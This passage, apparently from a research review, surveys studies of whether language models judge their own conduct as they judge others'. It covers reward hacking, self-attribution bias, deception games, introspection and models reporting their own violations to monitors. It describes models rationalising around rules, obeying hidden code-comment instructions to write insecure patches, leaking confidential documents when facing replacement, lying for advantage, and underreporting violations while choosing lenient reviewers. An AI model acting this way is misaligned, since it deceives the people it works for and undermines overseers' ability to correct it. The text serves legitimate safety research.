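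In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to hack came to hold those opinions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. If so, text that condemns deception should influence a model more easily than text that excuses it, because the condemnation agrees with nearly all of the model's other training text.

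That advantage may not be enough when reinforcement rewards the opposite. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a 20-billion-parameter model a set of rules through documents, examples and reinforcement, then rewarded it for breaking one of them. The model learned to break the rule, though in one of two settings it did so more slowly than a model without the rules. Some effects of the earlier training persisted in areas where the new rewards did not apply. Including reasons with the rules made little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, but Anthropic varied how well the assistant explained its own choices, and did not claim that its methods would withstand rewards for cheating. The reason that Khursheed and colleagues gave was also odd, since it derived honesty and the avoidance of harm from American interests.

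The model still retained the rules. Before giving a harmful answer, it usually generated an argument that the rule did not cover the request, and it did so much more often than the model that had never learned the rules.

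## Whether language models judge their own acts as they judge others'

A model that argues its way around a rule, as Khursheed and colleagues' model did, might judge the same answer more strictly if another model had written it. Researchers can check for this leniency by showing a model the same action twice, once as its own and once as an unlabelled example, and comparing the two verdicts.

### Self-attribution bias

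Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this test on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They use "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to judge an action more leniently when it takes the action to be its own. The researchers varied where the action appeared in the model's conversation with a user:

- New conversation: the user's message contains the action and asks the model to rate it.
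- Previous turn: the action is in an earlier assistant turn, as something the model has already done, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it in one response.

In one task, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how correct the patches were, and the software's tests showed which ones worked. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code, written as if by a maintainer, with instructions to do something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed, then asked it how risky each patch was or whether to approve it. A third task used 200 written scenarios about operating a computer, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. A fourth task put the model in a simulated office, where it faced replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

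When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn, mainly because it rated failing patches higher. In one of the settings with planted instructions, the bias made a model five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but at 0 when the leak was its own. Reversals in which it rated its own act as the riskier one were five to ten times rarer.

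Telling a model who wrote a patch typically moved its average rating by no more than half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. Putting another model's patch in the assistant's turn also often had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own. In the coding tasks, the large shifts appeared when the model had written the patch itself and the patch was in the assistant's turn.

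This pattern counts against two explanations. If the assistant's turn just made any rating more generous, other models' patches would get higher ratings too. And if a model overrated its failing patches because it had misunderstood the bug, it would presumably misunderstand it in a new conversation too. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the model recognises its own output, and that having produced it acts as a commitment that biases the later judgement. They leave the mechanism to future work.

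The bias does not always appear. In the scenarios about operating a computer, ratings shifted noticeably even though the researchers had written the actions. But when essays the models had not written were presented as their own, seven of the ten models judged them more strictly on average. Unlike people's leniency towards themselves, Claude Sonnet 4's bias did not change consistently with how much reasoning it could do. The tasks were short and fairly simple, so the size of the effect in long, realistic work is unknown.

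The results are partly encouraging for the first-person problem, because a model that condemns its own patch in a new conversation already has the right standard and can apply it to an action it took. Developers can therefore send each action to a new conversation for review before the agent carries it out. As in the text games, they would be connecting the verdict to the choice from outside the agent. They would also have to test the reviewer on the model's own actions, because tests on other models' actions can hide the bias.

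A model that judges its own work leniently may still recognise its own falsehoods. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. When models answered deceptively, they often reported that they could defend a claim they rated as probably false. Low correctness ratings identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for a falsehood, and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. The ratings also stayed low when the model assessed the same answer in a new conversation.

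There were exceptions among models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models rated their false answers as probably true. The questions were also about whether an answer was correct, not whether it was wrong to give it.

### Reminding a model that lying is wrong

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested whether a general moral statement changes what a model does. Eighteen models played a game against an opponent. The model secretly picks A or B and sends a message to the opponent, who then picks A or B. The model scores if the picks match, and the opponent scores if they differ. A model that has picked A therefore gains by saying it picked B, because an opponent who believes the message will pick A.

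Each model played each version of the game 144 times without being told to deceive. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not picked. When they added "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt, deception fell significantly in eight of the 18 models. It disappeared completely in GPT-4, but Llama 3 70B still deceived at a fairly high rate.

Eight out of 18 probably understates the effect, because some of the models had shown little sign of lying for advantage. In another version of the game, the other player had already picked when the message arrived, so a lie could achieve nothing. Eleven models lied significantly more when a lie could still work. These were the eight models that responded to the reminder, plus Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-OSS 20B.

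The reminder doesn't mention the model, so in these eight cases a norm about lying in general affected the model's own conduct. However, the word "remember" also hints that the user wants no lies, and a model trained to follow instructions could obey that hint without applying any norm to itself. To separate these explanations, researchers could have one character say the same sentence to another in a story and see whether the model still lied less.

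The game also can't show what kind of rule the model followed. It gives the model no chance to prevent other players' lies by lying itself, so a model with an own-conduct rule and a model with an impersonal rule would behave alike. Some models may have treated a false message as fair play, as people do with bluffing in poker. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

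### Reasoning about oneself and about others

To apply a norm to itself, a model has to reason about its own situation as well as it reasons about other people's. *EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reworded a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. In one original story, Alice puts celery in a basket and leaves, Bob moves it to a box, and the question is where Bob thinks Alice will look for it. In the new version, "you" move the celery, and the question is where you think Alice will look.

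All eight models did better with "you", by between 4.8 and 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 71.0% to 80.5%. People scored 97.4% on both versions. But the new wording also seems to make some questions easier, because a model only has to work out what Alice believes, rather than what Bob believes about Alice's belief. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that models reason better about themselves.

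van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, a draft review, report the opposite. They cite a 2024 paper by Hou's group for the claim that a first-person perspective severely hampers models, but the results in *EgoSocialArena* show an improvement for every model. They also cite a 2023 benchmark on which performance fell sharply when models had to take individual perspectives in a dialogue. A dialogue differs from a short story in many ways, though, so the pronoun may not explain the fall. All of these results are for models that are now well out of date.

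A newer experiment, in Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), finds a clear weakness in how models reason about themselves. It had 28 models play a team game in which players put objects into containers, move them around, and leave and re-enter the room. The model is then told which player will have to name the contents of a container, for one point. It can first give up half a point to tell another player something or ask for information, or it can pass. The model should tell its teammate if the teammate was out of the room when an object moved, and should ask if it left the room itself while others stayed.

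When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, recent models were as good as people at judging what a teammate knew, but none was notably better than chance at judging what it knew itself. Ackerman also asked six models direct questions about the same scenes. On average, they were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate's knowledge and 61.5% of the time about their own.

The models recognised that teammates who left the room might have missed something, but they didn't apply the same rule to themselves. The game involves knowledge rather than norms, but it shows that a model can reliably apply a principle to others and still fail to apply it to itself. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, accuracy on the self-knowledge task rose from 53.2% to 91.9%, so the models could use the information once they had it.

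Written reasoning helped too, and with it the best models got nearly everything right. Models that used "I" for themselves in their reasoning tended to do better than those that used "you", although some models wrote "I" very often but only repeated that they knew the answer. A model that acts without reasoning first may therefore be more likely to exempt itself from a rule it applies to everyone else.

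### What a self-report is evidence of

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. When a model had learned to choose risky gambles, 100% of its answers showed awareness of this. The figure was 82% to 85%, depending on the fine-tuning method, for a model that had learned to write insecure code, and 56% to 72% for a model that had learned to manipulate someone into saying a secret word.

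These models describe their own conduct correctly, but describing it does not stop them, as with the young children who correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers.

A model's reports about itself may not come from examining its own behaviour. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly the whole effect by adding a single fixed direction to the model's internal activity. A constant push towards risk might make a model both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when a user asks which it prefers. The directions for risky choices and insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. A model that can report one bad habit may therefore be unable to report another.

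Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, studied models' reports about their own current state. They added a pattern that stands for a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity. They then told the model that a researcher might have injected a "thought", and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Qwen3 235B reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer altered, and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%. Neither model reported one in the 80 trials where nothing had been added. The models named the right concept less than 14% of the time at every layer, and about three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

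The researchers then added a control that bears on whether models distinguish themselves from others. They injected a concept into the model as before, but showed it a transcript of a researcher talking to a different model and asked whether the other model had received a thought. At many layers, the model said yes about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At one setting, Qwen also reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

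At some layers, the model reported injections in itself more often than in the other model. Lederman and Mahowald once took this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in that interpretation when they found that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and that an equally long prompt about the model itself also produced few reports. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often did not disappear. They still think that the models detect at these layers that something is unusual, but not what it is.

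A "yes" in these experiments is still informative to a supervisor, since the models never said yes without an injection. But it doesn't show that the model has located the disturbance in itself. Suppose a model admits to deception in 40% of the cases where it has deceived someone, and in those same cases also accuses an innocent model 40% of the time. Its admissions are then not evidence that it can tell its own conduct from anyone else's. A test of self-reports therefore needs a matching question about someone else.

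### Training models to report their own violations

Without special training, models seldom volunteer their violations. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four recent models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The tasks were designed to lead the models to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer, or tailor advice to a personal detail such as the user's age. GPT-5 then read each full session and judged whether it contained anything to report.

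When reporting was optional, the models filed about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. The figure rose to 87 when the prompt required them to use at least one of the tools, and to 147 when it promised a better evaluation for doing so. A figure above 100 means the models were reporting things that weren't violations, so these figures don't measure how often the models confessed honestly. The extra reports were all about minor matters, and no model reported a violation as highly severe. In one case that GPT-5 rated as highly severe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash filed a report but described the problem as a low-severity bias.

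The models also favoured lenient monitors. When they could choose between an AI and a junior, senior or lead human reviewer, they mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer, and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models are able to report but unwilling. Some of the failures to report could instead come from self-attribution bias, if the models didn't judge their own conduct to be a violation. Showing each session to the same model in a new conversation would help separate the two explanations.

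Developers can train models to report more of their own violations. In OpenAI's confessions work of December 2025, which *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises, a model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession. The training rewards the confession for honesty separately from the task, so a model that cheats on a coding test and admits it can earn the honesty reward without losing any reward for the task. The trained models had a low rate of false negatives (violations they failed to confess).

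A confession is a first-person label supplied by the model itself. But someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest, and an overseer who missed a violation would reward the model for denying it. Khullar and colleagues also point out that a confession requires the model to assess something it has just produced, the 
situation in which they found models most lenient. A low rate of false negatives suggests that training can counteract much of this leniency, at least for violations that the developers know how to find.

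Admissions may also generalise beyond what a model practised. Models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions, a method called self-report fine-tuning, also admitted to hidden goals under adversarial questioning. Golchin and Wetter describe later work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to call a reporting tool when they were scheming. This training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

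*Split Personality Training* trains the confessor, an honest persona, in a set of added weights that stay switched off while the model does its main work. Training the persona therefore can't reduce the model's capability or improve its behaviour in that work. The confessions method trains the same weights that the model uses to act, so honesty in confessions could in principle spread to the main answers, though the separate rewards don't directly discourage cheating.

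Developers could penalise a model for any violation it confesses. But confessing would then lower the model's reward, so training would favour denying any violation that the overseer could not discover independently.
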